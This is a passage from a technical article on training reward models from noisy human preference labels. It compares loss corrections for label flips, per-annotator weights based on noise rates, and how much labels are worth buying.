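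For the logistic loss used in reward models, the formula simplifies. Since −log σ(Δ) = log(2cosh(Δ/2)) − Δ/2, and the first term is the same for Δ and −Δ, the correction affects only the second:

ℓ̃(Δ) = log(2cosh(Δ/2)) − Δ/(2(1 − 2ρ)).

The correction multiplies the term containing the label by 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 1.67 at ρ = 0.2 and 10 at ρ = 0.45. The corrected loss also equals the ordinary loss minus Δρ/(1 − 2ρ), a form that is easier to program. In a pooled dataset, the training code looks up each comparison's annotator and uses that person's ρ.

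The corrected loss is still convex in Δ, because subtracting a straight line from a convex function leaves it convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss is convex whenever the original loss has the same curvature for both labels. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss of support vector machines doesn't.

The corrected loss is convex but has no lower bound. The ordinary loss on a label can't fall below 0, and at Δ = 5, increasing the margin further can reduce that loss by at most 0.007. With ρ = 0.2, the corrected loss keeps falling by about 0.33 for each additional unit of margin. With ρ = 0.45, it falls by 4.5 per unit.

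### Overfitting in large networks

The proof of unbiasedness applies to a model chosen before anyone sees the labels. But training picks the model that best fits those labels, including the flipped ones. A large network can fit nearly every comparison individually because the same prompt and responses seldom appear more than a few times.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons have clear right answers and an annotator with ρ = 0.2 has flipped 200 of the labels. A model that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 10 has a corrected loss of −3.33 on each of the 800 unflipped labels and 13.33 on each of the 200 flipped ones. The average is 0, which is also its loss on the clean labels. A model that has memorised all 1,000 recorded labels with the same margin has an average corrected loss of −3.33, although its loss on the clean labels is 2.0. The ordinary loss is also lower for the memorising model,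 but by 2.0 rather than 3.33, so the correction increases the incentive to memorise.

Experiments on image classification show the same problem. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) studies an unbiased loss that, like the corrected loss, subtracts one estimated quantity from another. With deep networks, test performance got worse as the training loss went negative. A linear model on handwritten digits kept its training loss above zero and did reasonably well. *SIGUA* (2018) describes how a flexible network can also drive the corrected loss itself negative and then overfit.

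The error bound of Natarajan and colleagues guarantees little here. It contains the complexity of the model class multiplied by the steepest slope of the corrected loss. The slope grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ), and the complexity term is large for a network that can fit arbitrary labels. The bound also requires a bounded loss, and the logistic loss is bounded only if the rewards are.

Bounding the rewards is therefore one remedy. If the output layer limits every margin to between −4 and 4, the corrected loss at ρ = 0.2 can't go below −1.3. The drawback is that no predicted preference can exceed 0.98, which is tolerable in most projects.

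Another remedy is to put a floor under the average loss. The clean loss can't be negative, so a negative average over a batch must be an artefact of the sample. Training can ignore such batches, or take the absolute value of the average, which reverses the gradient and undoes some of the overfitting. This makes the estimate biased, but *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) shows for a related loss that the bias disappears as the sample grows. According to *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026), the bias shrinks exponentially fast for a fixed model. In the example above, a floor at zero would stop the memorising model at a margin of about 1 instead of 10. The floor limits overfitting less when many comparisons are close, because even the best model then has a clean loss well above zero.

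Penalising large weights is less dependable. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues tried it in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) with the "unhinged" loss, which is linear and has no lower bound. Training failed to converge when the penalty was weak and converged to very poor solutions when it was strong. Adding a batch normalisation layer just before the loss worked, as it keeps the outputs in a limited range. But in a reward model, fixing the spread of the rewards would also fix their overall scale, which is part of what the correction is meant to recover.

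Tuning rules that rely on the ratio of held-out loss to training loss also stop working once the training loss is negative. For example, Christiano and colleagues chose the strength of their weight penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss.

Early stopping works well because the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss when computed on comparisons not used to fit the model. It therefore requires no clean labels. The trainer sets aside some comparisons, computes the corrected loss on them after each stage of training, and keeps the model with the lowest value.

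However, the estimate can be imprecise. The variance formula in *Provably Robust DPO* implies that label flips give the corrected loss on a single label a standard deviation of |Δ|√(ρ(1 − ρ))/(1 − 2ρ). With 1,000 held-out labels and typical margins |Δ| of 2, the flips add a standard error of 0.04 to the average loss at ρ = 0.2, but 0.31 at ρ = 0.45. For comparison, a model that has learned nothing has a clean loss of 0.69. Held-out labels from the noisiest annotators are therefore of little use for deciding when to stop training.

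### The noisy-label likelihood

The alternative is to build the flips into the model's prediction. If the reward model predicts that the clean label will favour a response with probability σ(Δ), then the recorded label will favour it with probability (1 − ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

−log[(1 − ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ)].

Patrini and colleagues call this "forward" correction because it applies the noise to the prediction, and they call the corrected loss "backward" correction because it inverts the noise. After training, the trainer discards the flip step and uses the rewards as they are.

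The loss lies between −log(1 − ρ) and −log ρ, which at ρ = 0.2 means between 0.22 and 1.61. A single label therefore can't contribute a negative loss or an arbitrarily large one. The loss isn't convex, but this matters little for a neural network, whose training problem isn't convex anyway.

The two losses also differ in how hard each label pushes the reward margin. The table gives this push, the negative slope of the loss, at ρ = 0.2.

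| Margin Δ on the recorded label | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Noisy-label likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

*Provably Robust DPO* shows that the corrected loss adds a constant ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to the usual weight on each example's gradient. When a label is flipped, this makes the step in the wrong direction larger. The paper argues that steps in the right direction outnumber these, so the model still learns faster on average. This holds while the model is learning general patterns, but the added constant helps less once the model has started to memorise individual labels.

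Under the noisy-label likelihood, the push almost disappears when the rewards strongly favor the response that the annotator's label rejects. The push equals w − σ(Δ), where w is the probability, calculated from the current rewards, that the recorded label is clean. At Δ = −5, the recorded choice has probability σ(Δ) = 0.007 before the label is taken into account and w = 0.026 afterwards. The rewards hardly change because a flip is a much more likely explanation for the label than a mistake in the rewards.

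With the corrected loss, a label has little effect on a model that confidently disagrees with it. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels will barely move a model that has become confidently wrong about some type of response. The danger is greater when someone continues training an existing reward model on new data, because new reward models usually start with margins near zero, where the gradient is substantial.

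With unlimited data, if annotators record a preference for A with frequency q, both losses are lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). Because q = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ, this equals p, the clean preference probability. Patrini and colleagues prove the equivalent result for any number of classes. When p is exactly 0 or 1, neither loss has a finite optimum, and the margin keeps growing.

With a small sample, there may also be no finite margin that minimizes either loss. Suppose five annotators with ρ = 0.2 label the same pair. A 3–2 split gives an estimated clean probability of 0.67, a 4–1 split gives 1, and a unanimous vote gives 1.33. In the unanimous case, both losses keep decreasing as the margin grows, but the noisy-label likelihood soon flattens while the corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate.

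The model can still memorise flipped labels. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the loss under the noisy-label likelihood is 0.22 for the memorising model and 0.50 for the correct one, so the memorising model still has the lower loss, though by only 0.28. Toner (2023) finds in *Label Noise* that forward correction alone does not prevent overfitting, and proposes a lower bound on the training loss based on the average noise rate. At ρ = 0.2 and with clear preferences, no model can average a loss below 0.50 on new labels, so a training loss of 0.35 is a sign that the model has begun to memorise flipped labels.

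Christiano and colleagues used this likelihood in a 2017 paper, with ρ = 0.05 for every annotator, to allow for occasional random answers. They write that their modifications to the basic method helped in early experiments. However, they didn't include this one in their published tests of removing one component at a time, so the paper doesn't show how much it contributed.

Label smoothing uses a similar loss, but it shrinks the rewards further instead of restoring them. It trains towards probabilities of 1 − ρ and ρ instead of 1 and 0, using the loss (1 − ρ)ℓ(Δ) + ρℓ(−Δ). This has a plus where the corrected loss has a minus, and doesn't divide by 1 − 2ρ. If the clean preference probability is 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the model learns 0.74 with ordinary training and 0.64 with label smoothing, as if the noise had been applied twice. Label smoothing can still reduce overfitting.

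### Experiments comparing the losses

On image classification, Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually did better than the corrected loss, even when both used the true noise rates. In one test they randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a 32-layer network. The corrected loss lowered accuracy from 86.6% without correction to 83.0%, while forward correction raised it to 87.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. The two methods were closer with two classes, as in preference data. On film reviews where up to 40% of the labels in one class were wrong, a recurrent network scored 71.4% with no correction, 83.6% with the corrected loss and 84.7% with forward correction.

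*Provably Robust DPO* tested the corrected loss for training a reward model. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers built 10,000 training comparisons, left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, and flipped 40% of the labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train GPT-2 Large. The resulting reviews had an average true reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean.

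This is the best published result for the corrected loss in a reward model, but the conditions were favourable. The flips were purely random, the experimenters knew the rate, and the preferences were clear. Training also lasted only 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons, or 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time for memorisation.

Wang and colleagues compared both approaches with newer models and longer training. Their "Unbiased Reward Model" loss is −log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], with a = ρ/(1 − ρ). This is the negative log-likelihood of the noisy labels with a constant removed. Its optimum is unbiased, but despite the name, its expected value on noisy labels doesn't equal the clean loss. They also tested the corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO*.

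The experiments used dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data and summaries of Reddit posts, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped in addition to any errors already in the data. Each reward model was trained for three passes over the data. For the evaluation, a language model wrote 20 responses to each test prompt and the reward model picked the best. GPT-5 then compared that choice with the language model's default response. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the reward model's choice.

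| Model and loss | Dialogue, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 68.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, likelihood | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, ordinary | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
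| Qwen-3-1.7B, corrected | 65.7 | 62.5 | 52.1 | 76.8 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, likelihood | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

The likelihood had the highest average for both models. Most of its lead over the corrected loss came from the summaries. On dialogues, the Llama results were within 1.5 points of each other, which is about the standard error of a win rate based on 1,000 prompts. For both models, the corrected loss did worse than the ordinary loss on summaries with no added flips.

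On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, the team trained larger models without adding flips. Llama-3.1-8B won 68.9% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary loss, 63.6% with the corrected loss and 72.5% with the likelihood. Qwen-3-8B won 54.3%, 63.9% and 64.6%, respectively. The corrected loss lowered the win rate by about five points for Llama and raised it by nearly ten for Qwen, while the likelihood raised it for both.

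These experiments are less informative about noise correction than they appear. Wang and colleagues tuned ρ instead of measuring it, and reported the best of several values for each method. For the likelihood, they tried a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to noise rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, even on data to which they had added no flips. Their test picks the best of 20 responses, which depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Random flips shrink the reward differences without reversing them, so correcting the differences perfectly would hardly change which response is picked. The likelihood's advantage in this test therefore probably comes from ignoring labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, rather than from restoring the correct reward differences.

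### Misstating the noise rate

Wang and colleagues claim that overstating the noise rate does no harm with their loss, and they recommend a = 0.8 as a default. If that were right, one high value would work for every annotator, and there would be little reason to measure noise rates.

Their proof assumes that the clean preference is certain, meaning every careful person would choose the same response. The ideal margin is then infinite, so overstating the noise can't push the model past it. Their simulation makes the same assumption, since it draws labels for a single pair in which one response is always better.

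Most preferences are uncertain. Suppose careful people choose A 70% of the time and nobody makes an error. If the trainer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the learned probability is (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83. The reward difference rises from 0.85 to 1.61, almost double the true value. With the recommended a = 0.8, the assumed rate is 44%, and the loss has no finite optimum for any preference that people record more than 56% of the time. Training would then push the reward difference towards infinity for a 60–40 preference as well as for a 99–1 preference.

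If ρ is the true rate and ρ̂ the assumed one, the learned probability is

[(1 − 2ρ)p + ρ − ρ̂] / (1 − 2ρ̂),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The formula is the same for the corrected loss and the noisy-label likelihood. The next table gives the learned reward difference when the true noise rate is 0.1.

| Clean preference | True difference | Learned, assuming ρ = 0 | Assuming 0.1 | Assuming 0.2 | Assuming 0.3 |
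|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 2.20 | no limit | no limit |

For close calls, the learned difference is roughly the true one multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ̂). For strong preferences, assuming a rate that is too low by 0.1 shrinks the largest learned difference in the table by about a third, while assuming one that is too high by 0.1 lets it grow without limit.

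Neither of the tests by Wang and colleagues would have detected inflated margins. The first, best-of-20 sampling, uses only the ranking of the responses. In the second, they trained Qwen-3-1.7B on the dialogues by reinforcement learning, and the likelihood again beat the ordinary loss, by 60.3% to 55.0% with no added flips. But they used GRPO, which in its standard form rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. With two responses per group, as here, the rescaled rewards depend only on which response scored higher. Overstating the rate may well be harmless for a reward model that only ranks responses, but it is risky when the size of the reward affects training, as in the standard objective that balances reward against drift from the starting model.

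In a pool, misstated noise rates can also distort how rewards compare across subjects. If the trainer overstates the noise of annotators who label medical prompts and understates it for those who label code, the model will learn reward differences that are too large for medicine and too small for code.

When an estimated noise rate is uncertain, it is therefore better to use a value from the lower part of its range in the loss. Patrini and colleagues similarly suggest mixing the noise matrix with the identity matrix before inverting it when the inversion is unstable. With symmetric noise, this is the same as assuming a smaller ρ. An equal mix lowers a measured rate of 0.40 to 0.20 and reduces the amplification of the label term from 5 to 1.67.

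## Setting the weights from sample size and noise rate

After correction, each annotator's labels give an unbiased estimate of the clean loss, but the correction increases the estimate's variance, most of all for the noisiest annotators. For symmetric noise, the best weight for an annotator's corrected loss under Scott and Zhang's error bound is proportional to n(1 − 2ρ)², where n is the annotator's number of labels, ρ is their noise rate, and 1 − 2ρ is their reliability.

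### The weighted objective and its error bound

Suppose annotator i gave nᵢ labels, and let R̂ᵢ(f) be the average corrected loss of a predictor f on those labels. For a reward model, f gives the reward difference between two responses. Scott and Zhang minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ R̂ᵢ(f), where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1.

Since each R̂ᵢ is unbiased, so is their weighted average, whatever the weights. The choice of weights only affects how far the average is likely to stray from the true clean loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every predictor in the class is at most

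4KRL √(½ log(2/δ) × Σᵢ wᵢ²cᵢ²), where cᵢ² = (1/nᵢ) × [(1 + |ρᵢ⁺ − ρᵢ⁻|) / (1 − ρᵢ⁺ − ρᵢ⁻)]².

The constants K and R limit how large the predictor's outputs can be, and L is the steepest slope of the uncorrected loss, which is 1 for the logistic loss. None of them depends on the weights, so the best weights minimise Σᵢ wᵢ²cᵢ².

To find them, set the derivative of Σᵢ wᵢ²cᵢ² − λ(Σᵢ wᵢ − 1) with respect to each weight to zero. This gives 2wᵢcᵢ² = λ for every annotator, so wᵢ is proportional to 1/cᵢ²:

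wᵢ ∝ nᵢ(1 − ρᵢ⁺ − ρᵢ⁻)² / (1 + |ρᵢ⁺ − ρᵢ⁻|)².

The same reasoning applies to averaging independent measurements, where each should be weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. When the two noise rates both equal ρᵢ, the weight simplifies to nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)².

With these weights, Σᵢ wᵢ²cᵢ² equals 1/Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)². For a single annotator who never errs, it would be 1/n. The noisy pool therefore has the same error bound as

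n_eff = Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)²

error-free labels. This is its effective clean sample size. For other weights, the effective size is 1/Σᵢ wᵢ²cᵢ², which is always smaller.

### An example with three annotators

Suppose a careful expert (A), a typical crowd team (B) and a team that barely beats chance (C) all label the same kinds of comparisons.

| Annotator | Labels | Noise rate | Value per label, (1 − 2ρ)² | Worth in clean labels | Optimal weight | Weight by size alone |
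|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1,280 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1,600 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| C | 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

With optimal weights, the 32,000 labels are worth 3,080 clean ones. C supplies most of the labels but only 6% of the value.

van Rooyen and Williamson weight each source by its share of the labels, nᵢ/n, and prove an error bound for that choice. In practice, this is also what happens when a trainer replaces the loss with the corrected one and changes nothing else. The pool is then worth only 496 clean labels, because C has 63% of the weight and a corrected loss with a very high variance. Throwing away all of C's labels and weighting A and B optimally would give 2,880. Even weighting A and B by size alone would give about 2,190.

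Correcting the loss without changing the weights can be worse than doing neither, at least for ranking responses. When comparisons are close to even, the ordinary loss gives every label equal influence on the reward model, so the signal is proportional to Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ) = 7,600 and the random variation to √32,000. Squaring the ratio gives 7,600²/32,000, or the equivalent of about 1,805 clean labels, compared with 496 for the corrected loss. The ordinary loss will therefore order the responses more reliably, although the learned rewards will be much too close together. A trainer who corrects the loss for a pool with very noisy annotators should set the weights at the same time.

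With equal weights, one bad annotator can greatly reduce the value of the pooled labels. Scott and Zhang give the example of ten annotators with 100 labels each, nine with a noise rate of 1% and one with 49%. The 1,000 labels are equivalent to 864 clean ones under optimal weights, but only 4 under equal weights.

The optimal weights assume known noise rates, but the noise rate of an annotator like C is hard to measure. If the trainer uses the same estimate in both the loss and the weight, C's labels help the ranking of near-even comparisons only if the estimate is above about 0.39. Below that, dropping C would be better. With 50 gold questions, an annotator whose true rate is 0.45 will get an estimate below 0.39 about one time in five. Since dropping C loses only 6% of the pool's value, the safer policy is to leave out anyone whose noise rate could plausibly be 0.5, unless they can be tested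 at length.

The squared formula also gives a positive value to annotators with noise rates above 0.5. An annotator who reverses 70% of labels would be as informative as B if the trainer flipped all their answers. But Scott and Zhang's theorem excludes such annotators. The most likely causes of such a high rate are bad luck on the test or a misread instruction, so the trainer should find the cause before using the labels.

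### How hard each label pulls

The weight on one label is proportional to (1 − 2ρ)², while the correction multiplies the label's term in the loss by 1/(1 − 2ρ). The product is 1 − 2ρ. One of C's labels is first amplified ten times and then multiplied by 0.01, so it pulls a tenth as hard as an error-free label. A's labels pull 0.8 times as hard and B's 0.4 times. Written out for the logistic loss, each label contributes

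(1 − 2ρ)² log(2cosh(Δ/2)) − (1 − 2ρ)Δ/2,

and the trainer divides the total over all labels by n_eff.

Weighting also reduces the danger of the corrected loss having no lower bound. At large margins, the unweighted loss falls by ρ/(1 − 2ρ) per unit of margin, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.5, but the weighted loss falls by ρ(1 − 2ρ), which is at most 0.125. A large network can still lower its loss by memorising labels, but memorising the noisiest annotators' labels no longer lowers it the most.

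Some proposals weight by reliability itself instead of its square. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score that combines several measures of consistency. If that score equalled 1 − 2ρ and multiplied the ordinary loss on every label, each label would have the same influence as under the optimal scheme. On near-even comparisons, the ranking would then be as good as one learned from 3,080 clean labels. The rewards would still be too close together, because the first term of the loss would be weighted by 1 − 2ρ instead of (1 − 2ρ)². In the example, a true preference of 0.9 would become 0.66, compared with 0.60 for ordinary training.

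Linear weights are thus a reasonable choice with the ordinary loss when only the ranking matters. They are a mistake with the corrected loss, because the weight and the amplification cancel and every label again has equal influence. The pool is then equivalent to 1,805 clean labels.

### Weights for voting on one comparison

Researchers worked out how to weight unreliable judges long before anyone trained reward models. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, revisit a result that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. When several judges vote on one question with a definite answer, err independently and have known noise rates, the best rule gives each vote a weight of

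log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This is the log-odds that the judge is right. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add.

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, derive another set of voting weights by minimising an upper bound on the error rate, much as Scott and Zhang do for training. With two possible answers, their weights are proportional to 1 − 2ρ. They also show that, for judges near chance, these weights are proportional to the first-order approximation of the log-odds, since log((1 − ρ)/ρ) ≈ 2(1 − 2ρ).

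| Noise rate | log((1 − ρ)/ρ) | 2(1 − 2ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.96 |

A label's influence in reward-model training is therefore almost proportional to the best voting weight for B and C, but not for very accurate annotators. In a vote, an annotator with a 1% noise rate should overrule five annotators like B who all disagree, because the first annotator's weight of 4.60 is more than the five's combined weight of 5 × 0.85 = 4.25, but with linear weights the five would win easily.

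The difference arises because voting and training use labels for different purposes. A vote decides a single question, and a judge who never errs can decide it alone, so a judge's weight grows without limit as ρ approaches 0. In training, the labels are used to estimate how often careful people prefer each kind of response. Even an error-free label is only one sample of those preferences, so no label can count for more than one clean label.

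For the same reason, combining several labels into one by majority vote and training only on the winner usually wastes information. Suppose three annotators as noisy as B independently form preferences about the same near-even pair. Their separate labels are worth 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 clean labels, but their majority choice is worth only 0.36. Voting discards a quarter of the information because it records a 2–1 split and a unanimous choice as the same label.

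### Why the noisy-label likelihood needs no weights

A trainer who uses the noisy-label likelihood doesn't have to set weights, because the likelihood already gives unreliable labels less influence. At a margin of 0, a label from an annotator with noise rate ρ produces a gradient of size (1 − 2ρ)/2 with respect to the margin. The optimally weighted corrected loss produces the same gradient, so the two methods first update a new reward model in the same direction and differ only as the margins grow.

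Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about the true reward difference. It is the reciprocal of the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate from one such label could have. If careful people prefer A with probability p, an error-free label carries information p(1 − p). With flips, the recorded probability is q = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ, and the information is

(1 − 2ρ)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

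Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the value of a noisy label relative to a clean one on the same comparison:

(1 − 2ρ)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

For an even comparison, p and q are both 0.5, so the relative value is exactly (1 − 2ρ)². For any other comparison it is lower, because flips bring q closer to 0.5 than p is, which makes the recorded label more variable than the clean one.

| Annotator | Relative value at p = 0.5 | Relative value at p = 0.95 |
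|---|---|---|
| A (ρ = 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| B (ρ = 0.30) | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| C (ρ = 0.45) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

One of A's labels is worth four of B's when careful people split evenly between the two responses, and about seven when 95% of them prefer the same one. If every comparison were this one-sided, the whole pool would be worth about 890 clean labels instead of 3,080. When people agree almost completely, the labels are needed to estimate how rarely they choose the other response, and an annotator who errs 10% of the time picks that response by mistake about twice as often as careful people pick it deliberately. The likelihood adjusts for this on each comparison, which a fixed weight per annotator can't do.

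Explicit weights belong with the corrected loss. Adding weights of (1 − 2ρ)² to the likelihood would count reliability twice and, in the example, reduce the value of the pool on even comparisons from 3,080 to about 2,050.

In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) apply the same information argument to language models that learn partly from their own judgments. They combine N₀ error-free labels with N₁ labels from the model, which flip at rate ε, and calculate an effective sample size of N₀ + N₁(1 − 2ε)². They prove that this is an upper limit on the information, but then treat it as the exact amount. The limit is reached only when both responses are equally likely to be preferred, so the formula overstates the information in the model's labels when preferences are strong.

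In Xu and colleagues' first round on school mathematics problems, the preference labels that Llama3-8B produced matched GPT-5's judgment 79.7% of the time, and those from Qwen3-4B matched 91.1%. If GPT-5 was right and the errors were random, each Llama3-8B label was worth at most 0.35 clean labels, and each Qwen3-4B label at most 0.68. Adding such labels improved the trained models considerably, but Xu and colleagues used the same loss for both kinds of labels, with no correction or weighting, so the improvement doesn't test the formula.

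### What a label is worth buying for

The value per label also determines how much to pay for each one. Suppose B charges $0.50 per label. Since one of A's labels is worth four of B's, A is the better buy at any price below $2.00. If A charges $1.50, an extra $1,000 buys 667 labels from A, worth 427 clean ones, or 2,000 from B, worth 320. C would have to charge about three cents per label to match B's value for money.

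van Rooyen and Williamson give two rules for such purchases. The first comes from their upper bound on the error. It says to buy from the source with the lowest product of price and squared size of the corrected loss, until the budget runs out. For the loss that simply counts wrong answers, that size is (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

Van Rooyen and Williamson's second rule comes from a lower bound on the error of any learning method. The proof uses Le Cam's method, which compares two possible truths that call for different predictions. If the data look nearly the same under both, every method must do badly under at least one. Flipped labels make the two cases look more alike. The "clarity" of a source is the largest share of the difference that can remain after flipping, and for symmetric flips it is 1 − 2ρ. According to this bound, a pool can be worth at most Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ) clean labels, and the buyer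 should choose the source with the highest clarity per dollar.

| Rule | A is worth buying below | C is worth buying below |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, from the lower bound | $1.00 | $0.13 |
| Size of the corrected loss, from the upper bound | $1.21 | $0.05 |
| (1 − 2ρ)² | $2.00 | $0.03 |
| Fisher information at p = 0.95 | $3.61 | $0.03 |

At these prices, labels from A and C are as good value as B's labels at $0.50. An expert who charges $1.50 is too expensive under the first two rules but a bargain under the others.

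The squared rule is the one to use. In the example, clarity allows the pool to be worth up to 7,600 clean labels, but the best weights guarantee only the bound for 3,080. van Rooyen and Williamson note a similar gap between their bounds and say they do not know which bound is loose. The lower bound is the loose one, because its measure of the difference between the two possible truths shrinks only in proportion to 1 − 2ρ. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) studies how flips shrink other measures of difference. Under one standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a symmetric flip leaves at most a share (1 − 2ρ)² of the difference. Le Cam's argument then limits the pool to Σᵢ nᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ)² clean labels, up to a constant factor, so in general no training method can make C's labels worth much more.

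These prices leave out the paid time spent testing annotators. Someone who answers 50 gold questions and then labels 500 comparisons costs 10% more per useful label than the listed price. The prices also don't reflect that more labels on the same comparisons may be worth less than labels on new ones, particularly if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

Choosing which annotator labels which pair may help more than only choosing which annotators to hire. A comparison between evenly matched responses carries far more information about the reward difference than a one-sided one. If A labels an even pair and B labels a pair where one response is preferred 95% of the time, the total Fisher information is 0.162; if they swap, it is 0.052. The expert's time is therefore better spent on close calls, provided that the noise rates are the same there. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of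 RLHF, connect such choices to the statistical theory of experimental design. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to divide a fixed budget between different types of labels. It uses a small labelled set to estimate how the variance of the final result depends on the allocation, then assigns each item to a label type at random, with probabilities that minimise the variance for a given expected cost. Random assignment keeps the labelled items representative of the pool.

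### How far the theorem reaches

Scott and Zhang's 2019 bound applies only to kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, and it requires the constant R to limit the predictor's size. *Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2020) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks with bounded weights. Reward models have dozens of layers and no such bounds. A large enough network, trained for long enough, can memorise C's labels even if each label has a tiny weight.

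The bound is also loose. With a Gaussian kernel (K = 1) and margins of up to 4 (R = 4), the optimal weights guarantee with 95% probability that the measured loss is within 0.39 of the true loss. Size-only weights guarantee only 0.98, which is uninformative because a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take data equivalent to about 47,000 clean labels. The weights depend only on how the bound changes from one annotator to another, so a loose constant does not affect them. But weights that minimise an upper bound need not minimise the error, and the case for n(1 − 2ρ)² rests at least as much on its agreement with Fisher information at even comparisons.

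The experiments in both papers provide little evidence of how much the weights help, because they compare whole methods. They also test the method on a different problem, in which the learner sees groups of unlabelled items and knows only what share of each group belongs to each class. In the 2019 paper, the method had the best balanced accuracy in 16 settings, while two older methods were best in 13 and 15. It did much better in the 2020 paper. With groups of 512 items from a census dataset, it scored 0.867 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, and the older methods scored 0.726 and 0.688.

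The factor (1 + |ρ⁺ − ρ⁻|)² in the denominator of the 2019 formula is probably wrong for practical purposes. It penalises annotators whose two noise rates differ. For example, an annotator with rates of 0.2 and 0.2 gets a value per label of 0.36, while one with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.36/1.44 = 0.25, nearly a third less.

Under Fisher information, unlike under the bound, the second annotator's labels are slightly more valuable than the first's. On an even comparison, the second annotator records the first response as better with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A unit change in p changes that probability by 0.6, the same as for the first annotator. But a label with probability 0.6 has lower variance than one with probability 0.5 (0.24 against 0.25), so the relative value is 0.375, or 4% more than for balanced noise. The bound penalizes unequal rates because it depends on the worst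 case, the steepest slope of the corrected loss over both labels, rather than on an average, and unequal rates make one of the slopes steeper.

Scott and Zhang's 2020 formula has no such penalty. For each kind of label, it uses the number the annotator recorded and the probability that one of them is wrong. If the two classes are equally common, it gives 0.1875 for the unbalanced annotator and 0.18 for the balanced one, again a 4% difference in favour of unbalanced noise.

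This issue rarely arises with preference pairs. If the project randomises the display order and the trainer ignores it, both annotators have a symmetric noise rate of 0.2 and get the same weight. Recording the position and correcting for the two rates separately would recover the extra 4% on even comparisons, but the trainer would have to estimate two noise rates per annotator from the same number of gold questions.

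## Estimating reliability and reward together when rates are unknown

Testing every annotator with gold questions costs too much in a large crowd, but the preference labels also contain evidence of who makes mistakes. A trainer who knew the clean labels could count each annotator's errors, and one who knew the noise rates could infer the likely clean labels. Since both are unknown, expectation-maximization (EM) guesses one, uses it to estimate the other, and repeats. It can rank annotators well, but the labels often don't determine the overall noise level, so the trainer still needs some gold questions.

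### Expectation-maximization with repeated labels

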